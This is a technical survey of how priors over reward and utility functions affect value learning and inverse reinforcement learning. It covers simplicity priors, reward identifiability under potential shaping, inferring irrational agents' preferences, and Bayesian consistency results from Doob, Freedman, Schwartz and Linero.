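*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) examines "value-learners", agents based on AIXI that learn a utility function from experience. These agents average expected utility over many candidate utility functions, so they need a prior over the candidates. Since AIXI already weights its hypotheses about the environment by description length, weighting utility functions the same way is a natural candidate for this prior.

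The weights have a finite total if no program is the beginning of another. The numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary expansion starts with a given program of length $l$ fill an interval of length $2^{-l}$, which is the program's weight. Under this condition, the intervals for different programs don't overlap, so the weights add up to at most 1. Dividing each weight by the total turns the weights into probabilities.

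Programs are finite strings of bits, so the class of computable utility functions is countable. If each function in a countable class has a non-negative weight and the weights add up to 1, the probability of any subset is the sum of its members' weights. The observer doesn't need a σ-algebra of permitted events, and the measurability problems of continuous classes don't arise. Every prior over continuous functions excludes the step at position 0.6 on the track, but a prior over programs can include it, because "−30 beyond 0.6, otherwise 0" is a short program.

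A uniform prior still doesn't exist, for the same reason as on the real line. A shift can turn any candidate into any other, so infinitely many candidates would need the same probability. For any positive probability, every function beyond some program length must have less. In this weak sense every prior on the class eventually favours short programs, and the formula for $w(u)$ specifies how fast probability falls with program length.

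### Changing the reference machine

$K(u)$ depends on the machine. Suppose that on machine A the shortest programs for two utility functions have 100 and 300 bits. The prior odds are then $2^{200}$, or about $10^{60}$, to 1 in favour of the first. Suppose machine B works differently. If a program starts with 0, B stops reading and computes the second utility function. If it starts with 1, B runs the rest of the program on machine A. Machine B is also universal, but on it the shortest programs for the two functions have 101 bits and 1 bit. The odds are now $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, to 1 in favour of the second, a shift by a factor of $2^{300}$.

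A program for one machine can run on another if a fixed interpreter is added. If the interpreters in the two directions have $b$ and $c$ bits, changing machines changes any odds by at most a factor of $2^{b+c}$. This bound is reassuring in prediction, because each new observation can count against the worse hypothesis. It is less reassuring for values, because two utility functions may differ only on histories that nobody will ever observe, and then no observation can reduce the factor.

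Built-in operations make some utility functions shorter than others even in ordinary programming languages, which lack machine B's arguably contrived instruction for the second utility function. A difference of 30 bits changes the odds by a factor of about a billion.

### The case for simplicity, and its costs

The best argument for the prior is that it can compete with any rival that a program can compute. Suppose $Q$ is a computable prior on the same class. One way to describe $u$ is to describe $Q$ and then specify $u$ by a code that gives short names to the functions $Q$ makes probable. Up to a constant $c$ that depends on the machine,

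$$w(u)\ \ge\ 2^{-K(Q)-c}\,Q(u).$$

If an excellent prior over human values can be written as a 1,000-bit program, the simplicity prior needs at most about 1,000 more bits of evidence to match it, even if nobody has found that program.

The simplicity prior also generalises to unobserved cases. Suppose a person avoids police cars in every observed part of a track with 10,000 cells. Adding one arbitrary exception to this rule requires specifying a cell, which takes about 13 bits and makes the modified rule about 10,000 times less probable than the plain one. An independent prior over cells would give the observer no reason to expect the rule to hold in unobserved cells.

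But a person's values may not be simple. The utility function that is zero everywhere has a very short program and gives either answer to a question a probability of one half. If a person's utility function needs $L$ more bits than the zero function, then after $n$ yes-or-no answers its odds against the zero function are at most $2^{n-L}$, even if it predicts every answer perfectly. With $L=10{,}000$, the first 10,000 answers cannot make the true function more probable than the zero function. Simpler approximations would become more probable than both much sooner, but they omit the details that the prior penalises.

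Another problem is that the prior mean, which the agent would need for its decisions, doesn't exist if utilities are unbounded. Specifying a whole number $n$ takes at most about $2\log_2 n$ bits, so the function $2^nu$ has at least about $1/n^2$ of the weight of $u$. Its utilities are $2^n$ times as large, so the terms of the average grow without limit. Restricting utilities to the range from 0 to 1 solves this, but it also determines how strongly each candidate counts relative to the others.

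It is also impossible to compute the weights exactly, because no general procedure can determine which programs will return an answer. The agent's beliefs about the world are incomplete in a similar way. Wyeth and Hutter point out that some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only a finite beginning of the history, which some interpret as a chance of death. The agent therefore also has to value histories that break off.

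Practical work uses cruder measures of simplicity. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) call a policy goal-directed if it is much more likely to arise from optimising a random reward function than from choosing a policy at random. In one version, they draw sparse reward functions, which are near zero in most states, and they mention a simplicity prior as an alternative. Sparsity and simplicity are related, since it takes about 27 bits to specify which 3 of 1,000 states have a reward, but 1,000 bits to specify a random label of good or bad for every state. A policy's score depends on which distribution of reward functions they use.

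All these calculations also assume that the observer knows how the person's choices depend on their values. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) drops that assumption and argues that simplicity alone cannot separate a person's values from their irrationality. This is one of several cases in which behaviour cannot distinguish between reward functions, so the choice between them depends on the prior.

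## Where behaviour cannot distinguish rewards and the prior decides

Each morning a person either stays at home, for a reward of 0, or takes a train to the coast, where her day ends. She takes the train on 73% of mornings. An observer who uses the Boltzmann choice model with $\alpha=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$ can infer that the trip is worth 1 more to her than staying at home. If $x$ is the reward of the ride and $y$ is the reward of being at the coast, then $x+0.9y=1$. She may enjoy the ride and not care about the coast ($x=1$, $y=0$), or dislike the ride and love the coast ($x=-8$, $y=10$). Observing more mornings cannot separate these explanations, however many are observed, because both predict that she takes the train 73% of the time.

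### Reward functions that predict the same behaviour

A reward equivalence class is a set of reward functions that all assign the same probability to any given observation of behaviour. In the train example, all the pairs with $x+0.9y=1$ form one class. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) describe the classes for several kinds of data by working out which changes to a reward function do not affect the data's probabilities.

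The best-known change is potential shaping. Choose any function $\Phi$ on the states, called a potential, that is zero wherever an episode ends. Then replace the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ with

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

A potential of −10 at the coast turns a reward for the ride into a reward for being at the coast. The ride's reward becomes $1+0.9\times(-10)=-8$, and the reward for the time at the coast becomes $0-(-10)=10$. Along any path, the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. On a path that never ends, this requires a bounded potential. The values of all actions in a state therefore change by the same amount, so the best action and the Boltzmann probabilities stay the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies for any transition probabilities.

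Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the whole class for a known environment. They assume the maximum-entropy model that GPIRL uses, with a rationality coefficient added. Suppose the observer knows the exact probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ of every action in every state. For any function $v$ on the states, exactly one reward function explains this policy and gives the states the values $v$:

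$$R(s,a)=\frac1\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}v(s').$$

The same argument works for the Boltzmann choice model if we divide $\pi(a\mid s)$ by the probability of the most likely action in $s$. The policy does not constrain $v$. With 10 states and 5 actions, a reward function has 50 unknown numbers. The policy gives only 40 independent equations, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the 10 values of $v$ remain free.

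Letting the reward also depend on the next state adds another ambiguity. If the train reaches the coast half the time and breaks down otherwise, rewards of 10 and −8 for the two outcomes predict the same choices as a reward of 1 for both, because only the average matters. Skalse and colleagues prove that shaping and redistributing reward across next states without changing its average are the only ambiguities under the Boltzmann model with a known $\alpha$. Other kinds of data can leave either more or less ambiguity.

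| Unlimited data of this kind | What the observer still cannot determine |
|---|---|
| All optimal actions in every state | Anything that leaves the same actions optimal, including the scale of the rewards |
| Boltzmann choices of actions | Shaping, and redistribution over next states |
| Boltzmann comparisons of whole paths from the start | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and rewards of unreachable transitions |
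| Boltzmann comparisons of path fragments of any length | Rewards of impossible transitions |

An expert who never makes mistakes reveals less about the reward than one who sometimes does, because an observer can infer from how often the expert makes a mistake how much reward it loses. Asking people to compare fragments of behaviour reveals the most. It would settle the train example, since the observer could ask whether the person would take the ride if the day ended at the station. But this assumes that people can judge a fragment without thinking about what would normally follow.

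### The posterior keeps the prior's proportions

Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ belong to the same class, and let $O$ be any set of observations. By definition the two likelihoods are equal, so they cancel in Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(R_1\mid O)}{P(R_2\mid O)}=\frac{P(R_1)\,P(O\mid R_1)}{P(R_2)\,P(O\mid R_2)}=\frac{P(R_1)}{P(R_2)}.$$

If the observer initially considers the pleasant ride three times as probable as the pleasant coast, the ratio is still three to one after ten thousand mornings. Under a continuous prior, each reward function has probability zero, but the same cancellation shows that the conditional distribution within a class never changes. Evidence can only move probability between classes. Even with unlimited data, the observer ends up with the prior restricted to a single class.

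For a numerical example, take two options with rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$. A person has chosen between them so many times that the observer is certain that $r_1-r_2=1$. The prior gives the rewards independent normal distributions with mean 0 and variances $v_1$ and $v_2$. Conditioning on the difference gives

$$\mathbb{E}[r_1]=\frac{v_1}{v_1+v_2},\qquad \mathbb{E}[r_2]=-\frac{v_2}{v_1+v_2},$$

and both rewards have a remaining variance of $v_1v_2/(v_1+v_2)$. Now the observer has to choose for this person between option 2 and a third option, which the observer knows to be worth −0.3.

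| Prior variances of $r_1$ and $r_2$ | Mean of $r_1$ | Mean of $r_2$ | Probability that option 2 beats the third | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.39 | Third option |
| 4 and 1 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.54 | Option 2 |

Two learners with these priors agree about everything the person has done and would predict her future choices between options 1 and 2 equally well. They choose differently for her because one was initially less sure about option 1, although option 1 is not available in the choice they make for her.

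### When the choice within a class matters

The disagreement doesn't matter as long as the options and the dynamics stay the same. Shaping $R$ with two different potentials gives two members of the same class, and their average is also a member because it equals $R$ shaped with the average potential. The posterior mean over a class therefore belongs to the class, however the prior divides the probability among the members. Since all members have the same optimal policies, two observers who have identified the right class will act identically in the environment where they learned it.

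Suppose the railway company then reroutes the train to a quarry, which the observer knows to be worth 0. If the person likes the ride, taking the train is still worth 1 and she will do so on 73% of mornings. If she only put up with the ride to reach the coast, taking the train is now worth −8 and she will do so about once in 3,000 mornings. An observer whose prior gives $x$ and $y$ independent normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1 infers that the ride is worth 0.55 and would put her on the train. Another observer has the same prior except that the mean for $x$ is −2, because this observer expects rides to be tiresome. This observer infers that the ride is worth −0.34 and would keep her at home.

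This example doesn't contradict Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem, which covers all transition probabilities, because the theorem concerns rewards that depend on the next state. With such rewards, shaping changes the reward for riding to the coast but not the reward for riding to the quarry, so the new route is still worth 1 under both explanations. In the example, the observer attached one reward to the ride, wherever it goes, and that reward already includes the effect of the old destination.

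Letting the reward depend on the next state doesn't solve the problem, however, because the observer has never seen a train go to the quarry, so the reward for that transition could be anything. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, whatever expected rewards we choose for the actions whose transition probabilities have changed, some reward function fits all the old behaviour and gives exactly those expected rewards in the new environment. They conclude that such data alone can't guarantee anything about the new environment.

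A related problem in economics is the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that decision rules estimated under one government policy change when the policy does. Cao and colleagues cite the critique to explain why finding some reward function that fits isn't enough for prediction. Anyone who learns a reward function to use in a new environment faces the same difficulty. For imitation in the old environment, it would be simpler to copy the agent's policy.

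### Why a flat prior within each class does not help

On a continuous track, an observer who wants to be neutral cannot treat all members of a class alike. A potential can be any bounded function of position, and different potentials give different reward functions, so the class is a shifted copy of an infinite-dimensional space. The non-existence theorem rules out a uniform distribution on it.

A flat prior also fails with finitely many states. In the example with $r_1-r_2=1$, it leaves $r_2$ uniform on the whole real line. This distribution is improper and has no mean to compare with −0.3. More data can't make it proper, because the likelihood is constant along the class.

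Bounding the rewards gives the observer a proper distribution, but the bounds then determine which option the observer picks. If both rewards lie between −1 and 1, $r_2$ is uniform between −1 and 0 with a mean of −0.5, and the observer picks the third option. If both lie between −1 and 2, $r_2$ is uniform between −1 and 1 with a mean of 0, and the observer picks option 2.

Restricting the form of the reward function can greatly shrink the class of rewards that behaviour cannot distinguish. Cao and colleagues work through a control problem with a continuous state, linear dynamics and normal noise. If the observer assumes that the reward is quadratic in the state and action, only three numbers remain free, one of which adds a constant to every reward. Like a fixed list of features, this assumption excludes every reward function outside the chosen form.

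Another approach is to pick one representative from each class. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use the member whose squared rewards have the smallest sum. To measure the distance between two reward functions, they replace each with its representative, scaled to length 1. The distance is then zero exactly when the two functions rank all policies the same way, whereas ordinary distance would count a reward function and its double as different.

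As an estimate of someone's values, though, the smallest member is just the most probable one under a normal prior with mean 0 and equal variances. For $r_1-r_2=1$ it is $(0.5,\,-0.5)$, the first row of the table above. Giving the second square four times the weight of the first changes it to $(0.8,\,-0.2)$.

### Choi and Kim on posterior means and hidden priors

*MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) compares two ways to extract a single reward function from a posterior. One is the posterior mean, which Ramachandran and Amir recommend. The other is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the reward function with the highest posterior density.

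Their example is a chain of five states. One action moves the agent right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other returns it to the leftmost state. The true rewards are 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between, so trying to move right is always optimal. The observer knows the three middle rewards and sees the optimal action in every state. The prior on the two end rewards is normal with standard deviation 1, centred on the true values, and restricted to the range from 0 to 1. Even so, the posterior mean implies the wrong action in the leftmost state, and with a uniform prior it implies the wrong action in the two leftmost states. The MAP estimate gives the optimal policy with both priors.

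The restriction to $[0,1]$ explains much of this. A normal density with standard deviation 1 is almost flat over that range, so the restricted prior still peaks at the true rewards, but its means are 0.47 and 0.54 instead of 0.1 and 1. If the agent stays put whenever it would run off an end of the chain, moving right from the leftmost state is optimal only when the left reward is less than about 0.26 times the right one. The ratio of the prior means is 0.87, and the observations don't reduce it enough. The example doesn't refute the result that the posterior mean gives the highest expected return, since that expectation is taken over the observer's own posterior.

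Choi and Kim also tested MAP estimates on grids divided into square regions, with one unknown reward weight per region. The observer saw ten 50-step paths from an optimal expert. The first pair of error columns below gives the distance between the true and learned weights, and the second pair gives the value an agent loses by following the learned reward. "True" refers to the normal distribution from which they drew the weights.

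| Grid | Weights | Weight error, uniform prior | Weight error, true prior | Value loss, uniform prior | Value loss, true prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 24 | 36 | 4.45 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 24 × 24 | 144 | 8.46 | 1.30 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| 24 × 24 | 576 | 13.87 | 2.40 | 1.06 | 0.40 |
| 32 × 32 | 64 | 5.68 | 0.94 | 1.63 | 0.41 |
| 32 × 32 | 256 | 10.50 | 1.62 | 1.34 | 0.77 |
| 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 18.21 | 3.17 | 2.17 | 0.87 |

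With 36 weights, the uniform prior produced a weight error more than five times as large but a slightly smaller value loss. The scale of the weights, which doesn't affect the optimal policy, probably accounts for part of the difference in weight error. Under the Boltzmann likelihood, larger weights make the actions of an expert who always acts optimally more probable, and a uniform prior doesn't penalize larger weights within its bounds.

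The small errors under the true prior are also weak evidence that the observer learned much from the expert. Choi and Kim give the variance of the weights as 0.1, but the errors fit a standard deviation of 0.1 much better. If the standard deviation is 0.1, guessing zero for every weight would give an error of about 3.2 with 1,024 weights, where the MAP estimate's error was 3.17, and 2.4 with 576 weights, where it was 2.40. Nearly all of the accuracy would then come from the prior shrinking the estimates towards zero.

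In the other five settings, the true prior reduced the value loss, by a factor of four on the larger grid with 64 weights. The prior is harmless in an unchanged environment only when there are enough data to identify the right class, and 500 steps are too few on a grid of 1,024 states.

A researcher can also use a prior without writing one down. Choi and Kim show that several older algorithms compute MAP estimates, each with its own measure of how well a reward function fits the behaviour.

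| Algorithm | Measure of fit | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's method for sampled paths | Expert's return minus the best possible return | Uniform |
| Maximum margin planning, without its loss function | The same difference, or its square | Gaussian |
| MWAL, a game-theoretic method | The learned policy's smallest advantage over the expert on any feature | Uniform |
| Policy matching | Squared difference between predicted and observed action frequencies | Uniform |
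| Maximum-entropy IRL | Log probability of the observed paths | Uniform |

"Uniform" here means uniform over the feature weights. Under such a prior, all members of an equivalence class that lie within the bounds have the same posterior density, so which one the algorithm returns depends on where its search began.

### Inferring values and irrationality together

So far the observer has known how the person's choices depend on her values. Suppose instead that the rationality coefficient $\alpha$ could be negative, meaning that she tends to pick what she likes least. If she chooses option 1 over option 2 in 73% of cases, she may have $\alpha=1$ and value option 1 more by 1, or have $\alpha=-1$ and value it less by 1. If the prior treats positive and negative $\alpha$ alike and is symmetric in the rewards, the posterior mean of the difference in reward is zero whatever she chooses. Most people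 would insist that $\alpha$ is positive, but they can't have learned this from choices alone.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, generalises this problem. A planner here is any function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, so a person's planner includes all their biases and mistakes. The observer knows the person's policy exactly and looks for a planner and a reward function that together produce it. Every reward function belongs to some such pair, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always returns the observed policy. The pairs that fit form a single equivalence class, and their relative probabilities are the same in the posterior as in the prior.

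A description-length prior seems a natural way to choose between the pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann show that three absurd pairs are nearly as short as any that fit:

- a reward of zero everywhere, with a planner that always returns the observed policy;
- a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that maximises immediate reward;
- the negative of that reward, with a planner that minimises immediate reward.

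A program can compute the policy by running any pair of planner and reward function that fits the behaviour, and a few more instructions turn the policy into any of the absurd pairs. Each absurd pair is therefore at most a few instructions longer than the shortest pair that fits. Negating a sensible reward function and adapting the planner to match also gives a pair of about the same length, according to which the person wants the opposite of everything we would say she wants.

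The proof shows that the absurd pairs are nearly as short as the shortest pair, but the sensible pair may still be shorter. If a person is almost rational, the most compact description of her policy may be her values plus an ordinary planner. The absurd pairs would then have to contain that description and add to it, so the prior would slightly favour the sensible pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that real people are not like this. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account has to specify how much of each choice is bias and how much is preference. People from different cultures disagree about this, and individuals even change their minds, so the policy alone doesn't seem to determine the answer. If specifying it takes 50 extra bits, the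 odds against the sensible account are about $10^{15}$ to 1, and observing behaviour cannot improve them. This is the weakest step in the argument, and they present it as a conjecture with qualitative support.

The negated pair is harder to dismiss, because the reply about near-rational people doesn't affect it. Two negations might add ten bits to the description, which would make the negated values about a thousand times less probable than the sensible ones. But the difference in length depends on the reference machine, and on some machines the negated pair is shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that a suitable machine could make the sensible pair shortest of all. However, one would already have to know which pair is sensible to choose such a machine on purpose.

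They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", beliefs about what counts as approximately rational that don't come from observation. Since people often agree about one another's mistakes, they must already share some of these assumptions. One approach they mention starts from a planner close to the Boltzmann model and adjusts it to fit systematic errors, which amounts to a prior centred on noisy rationality. Assuming one fixed planner would remove the ambiguity, but Skalse and Abate find that even a very mild error in the assumed planner can cause a very large error in the inferred reward.

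### Searching over classes

The remaining remedies assume a known planner. One is to stop an algorithm from treating equivalent reward functions as unrelated. BO-IRL, introduced in *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization* (Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), uses a Gaussian process to predict how well untested reward functions will fit the demonstrations. It places the Gaussian process over the reward function's parameters $\theta$, whereas GPIRL places it over states. BO-IRL worked poorly with an ordinary kernel, because two distant values of $\theta$ may give equivalent reward functions that fit equally well.

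Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore map each $\theta$ to a new point before applying the kernel. For a demonstrated path $\tau$, they sample other paths $\tau'$ at random with the same start and length, and compute

$$\rho_\tau(\theta)=\frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau)}}{e^{R_\theta(\tau)}+\sum_{\tau'}e^{R_\theta(\tau')}},$$

where $R_\theta(\tau)$ is the discounted reward along the path. Shaping subtracts the starting state's potential from every total, which cancels in the fraction. It also adds a term for the final state, which shrinks with the length of the path. With $\gamma=0.9$ and 50 steps, that term is 0.5% of the final state's potential. Reward functions that differ only by shaping therefore end up at nearly the same point, and the kernel treats them as one.

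On a simulated road network, BO-IRL matched the expert's return after an average of 2 iterations, compared with 98 for Ramachandran and Amir's sampler. On a small grid, BO-IRL needed 16 iterations and the sampler needed 630, although the sampler succeeded in 80% of runs and BO-IRL in 70%. The sampler also concentrated on reward functions near the true one and missed others that fit equally well. Under the uniform prior that Balakrishnan and colleagues used, equivalent parameter settings must have equal posterior density, so the sampler missed those functions because of sampling error, not because of the evidence.

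BO-IRL finds the classes of reward functions that fit, but it doesn't determine which reward function in a class is right, or which class to prefer when several fit. In one test, a robot arm had to reach a target, and the unknown reward included the distance at which the arm counted as having arrived. The search later found a reward function with a higher likelihood and a much larger distance, which rewarded the arm for being anywhere in a wide region, and the success rate of the learned policies fell. A prior favouring small distances would have prevented this.

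### Reporting every reward function that fits

Instead of choosing one reward function, an observer can report the whole feasible set, meaning every reward function compatible with the behaviour. Choi and Kim write out the linear inequalities that define this set when the expert is optimal and there are finitely many states. For a maximum-entropy expert, Cao and colleagues' formula gives the set, with one reward function for each function $v$. In the train example, the observer would report $x+0.9y=1$, and anyone planning for the new route could see that the data don't determine the sign of $x$.

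The report shows where to ask another question, but a planner that has to act without asking still needs a rule. One rule is to minimise worst-case regret, the most the planner could lose by not picking the better option. Suppose again that $r_1-r_2=1$, with rewards between −1 and 1, so that $r_2$ lies between −1 and 0. Choosing the third option, worth −0.3, can lose at most 0.3, while choosing option 2 can lose 0.7, so the rule picks the third option. With rewards between −1 and 2, the maximum losses are 1.3 for the third option and 0.7 for option 2, so the rule picks option 2. This rule avoids assigning probabilities within the class, but the choice still depends on the bounds, as it did with the uniform distribution.

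Feasible sets are least useful when the person's planner is unknown, because every reward function then fits the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann take a theorem from earlier work on corrupted rewards, which says that any policy in this situation risks at least half the largest regret that any policy could have.

### Demonstrations from several environments

Observing how the same rewards affect behaviour under different conditions can shrink the class of reward functions that fit the behaviour. Suppose a second person has the same rewards for the ride and the coast but a discount factor of 0.5. If both people like the ride for itself, the trip is still worth 1 to the second person, who will take the train on 73% of mornings. If they travel for the coast, the trip is worth $-8+0.5\times10=-3$ to the second person, who will take it on only 5% of mornings.

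Cao and colleagues prove that two such policies usually determine the reward function up to an added constant, provided the two experts have the same reward function and differ enough in their discount factors or transition probabilities. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition in terms of shaping. The reward remains ambiguous if some non-trivial shaping in one environment changes the rewards exactly as a shaping in the other does.

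Cao and colleagues tested their result on a random problem with 10 states and 5 actions, giving the algorithm exact policies and transition probabilities. Given only the policy for a discount factor of 0.95, it found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but did not match the true ones. When it was also given the policy for a discount factor of 0.25, it recovered the true rewards up to a constant, with small numerical errors.

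With real data, the environments also have to differ substantially. In the train example, $y$ is the difference between the trip's values to the two people, divided by the difference between their discount factors. If the observer misjudges the first difference by 0.1, the error in $y$ is 0.25 for discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, but 10 for discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89. The observer must also know both discount factors and be right in the prior belief that the two people have the same values.

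A deadline can provide the variation with only one person. On the last step before the deadline, the person has nothing to plan for beyond a final reward that the observer knows, so their choice probabilities reveal the differences between immediate rewards. One step earlier, the probabilities also depend on the value of the next state. Kim, Garg and colleagues showed in 2021 that, in environments without randomness, this can identify a reward function that doesn't change over time. Cao and colleagues extend the result to environments with randomness. In their example, an agent can move from A to B or C, from C to B, and from B back to A, and seven steps are enough to identify the reward function.

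Cao and colleagues also study rewards that depend only on the state. In the train example, this assumption rules out any reward for the ride itself, so the coast must be worth $1/0.9\approx1.11$. One policy is then enough to identify the reward, but only because the prior assigns zero probability to her liking the train ride.

Even the constant that these methods leave undetermined can matter in a new situation. Adding 0.2 to the reward of every step doesn't change how an agent that can never stop should behave. Suppose the agent later gets the option to stop, and stopping is worth 0. It should then stop if it gets −0.1 at every step and continue if it gets 0.1. Its earlier behaviour would have been the same with either reward, so an observer who has to decide for it must rely on the prior.

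## Whether more data corrects a badly chosen prior

More data about the same kind of choice can at best identify the right equivalence class of reward functions, because the prior fixes the relative probabilities within each class. Whether the data can identify the class depends on what is wrong. The prior may exclude the truth by giving some neighbourhood of the true reward function probability zero. It may include the truth but give its neighbourhood so little probability that learning takes very long. Or the prior may be reasonable, but the observer has the wrong model of how people choose.

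In a simple questionnaire, a person sees a position $s$ on the track and chooses between it and a reference outcome that the observer knows to be worth 0. Under the Boltzmann model with $\alpha=1$, she picks the position with probability $1/(1+e^{-R(s)})$. Her choice probabilities therefore determine $R$ itself, rather than only its equivalence class, at every position the observer asks about.

### Doob's theorem

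The most general guarantee comes from a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949 with only a sketch of a proof. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) supplies the details. The theorem assumes that different reward functions predict different behaviour, that observations are independent given the reward function, and that the true reward function is a random draw from the observer's prior. Under these assumptions, with probability 1, the posterior concentrates in every neighbourhood of the true reward function.

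The core of the proof is a martingale argument. Let $B$ be any event about the reward function. The observer's expectation of tomorrow's probability for $B$ equals today's probability, so the sequence of probabilities is a bounded martingale and therefore converges. An infinite sequence of observations determines every choice probability and therefore the reward function, so the limit must be 1 if the truth is in $B$ and 0 if it is not.

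The theorem's weakness is that "with probability 1" refers to the observer's prior. An observer who puts all probability on a single reward function satisfies the theorem and never learns anything. Miller replies that the theorem is useful for a well-chosen prior. If the reward function is a list of $N$ numbers and the prior density is positive everywhere, learning can fail only on a set of Lebesgue measure zero. He concedes that the theorem doesn't establish whether learning succeeds for any particular truth, and that in infinite dimensions the exceptional set can be very large.

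Doob's theorem does not guarantee that an observer whose Gaussian prior has a standard deviation of 10 will learn a reward function drawn from an otherwise identical prior with a standard deviation of 11, because each prior assigns probability zero to a set containing almost every reward function drawn from the other. *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models* (2012) raises the same objection to natural-looking priors, whose null sets can be much larger than one would expect.

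### When full support is not enough

A prior has full support if its support includes every candidate. David Freedman showed in 1963 that, with such a prior, the posterior converges to the truth as data accumulate if an observation has only finitely many possible values, but may not if it has infinitely many. In his counterexample, the data are whole numbers from a geometric distribution with parameter 1/4, but the posterior from a prior with full support converges to a geometric distribution with parameter 3/4.

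According to *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016), some statisticians objected that Freedman had to know the true distribution to build the bad prior. In 1965 he answered with a stronger result that doesn't require this knowledge. He showed that the pairs of true distribution and prior for which learning succeeds are negligible in a topological sense. This sense of "negligible" is unrelated to how people choose priors, so the result warns that learning can fail but doesn't estimate how often. In 1986, Persi Diaconis and Freedman studied a prior that a statistician might plausibly use to find the centre of a symmetric distribution. For some true distributions, the posterior keeps returning to two wrong values.

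Linero (2026), in *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency*, gives a failure that is easier to follow, and reports seeing it in a manuscript under review. Suppose an observer asks many people for their favourite position on the track and wants to learn how favourites are distributed. The prior is a Dirichlet process centred on a guess $H$, with an unknown concentration $\eta$ that expresses how much to trust $H$. After $N$ answers, the estimate for a given $\eta$ is

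$$\frac{\eta}{\eta+N}\,H+\frac{N}{\eta+N}\,(\text{observed frequencies}).$$

If $\eta$ were fixed, the weight on $H$ would vanish as answers accumulate, but the inferred $\eta$ grows with the number of answers when favourites vary continuously. Draws from a Dirichlet process put all their probability on countably many positions, so the model predicts that some people will name exactly the same favourite. When favourites vary continuously, no two people do, and only a large $\eta$ makes this absence of ties likely.

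Linero proves that the outcome depends on how fast the prior on $\eta$ falls off. Suppose $H$ is uniform on the track and everyone's favourite is in fact in the right half.

| Prior on the concentration $\eta$ | Final weight on $H$ | Final estimate of the share in the right half |
|---|---|---|
| Half-normal | 0 | 1.00 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Half-Cauchy | 1 | 0.50 |

The exponential row comes from solving $\frac1t-\log\big(1+\frac1t\big)=1$ for the limit $t$ of $\eta/N$, which gives $t=0.47$ and a weight of $t/(1+t)$. With the half-Cauchy, the observer ends up ignoring an unlimited amount of data, even though all three priors look like harmless ways to express ignorance about $\eta$. Linero notes that the problem disappears if each observation depends noisily on a draw from the process. The models that cluster demonstrators by reward function have this form, since the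 observer sees only behaviour and never the reward functions.

### Schwartz's condition

In 1965 Lorraine Schwartz found a condition that guarantees learning for a specific truth. It uses relative entropy, also called Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence an average observation provides against a wrong hypothesis. For a true reward function $R_0$ and a candidate $R$, it is

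$$D(R_0,R)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(a\mid s,R_0)}{P(a\mid s,R)}\right],$$

where the expectation runs over the questions and over answers generated by $R_0$. If a position is worth 1 and a candidate makes it worth 0, the person picks it with probability 0.73 instead of 0.5, and $D=0.111$. Each answer then multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by a typical factor of $e^{0.111}\approx1.12$. Prior odds of a million to one against the truth take about 125 answers to overcome. Even the factor of $2^{300}$ that came from changing the reference machine takes only about 1,900, provided that the two utility functions differ on something the observer can ask about.

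Schwartz requires the prior to give positive probability to the set of candidates with $D(R_0,R)<\varepsilon$, for every $\varepsilon>0$. If that set has probability $c$, its members together retain a weight of roughly $ce^{-n\varepsilon}$ after $n$ observations. A candidate with a larger relative entropy $d$ retains about $e^{-nd}$, so its share of the posterior shrinks to nothing. With infinitely many wrong candidates, however, some will always fit the data by luck. Schwartz therefore also requires statistical tests that distinguish the truth from everything outside a neighbourhood of it, with error probabilities that fall to zero. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) notes that this guarantee improves on Doob's theorem because it holds at every truth that meets the condition, not just at almost every one.

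Linero's prior has full support but fails the condition. Each draw from it is a distribution concentrated on countably many positions, which gives probability zero to the exact answers that a continuous distribution produces, so the relative entropy is infinite for every draw.

### Guarantees for inverse reinforcement learning

*Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a version of Schwartz's theorem for IRL, in which the posterior concentrates on the reward functions that predict the same behaviour as the true one. The theorem gives no rate for this concentration. The proof assumes a bounded, closed set of reward functions with finitely many parameters. It also replaces the Boltzmann likelihood with one estimated from demonstrations by other experts whose reward functions the observer knows, and the number of these demonstrations must also grow without limit.

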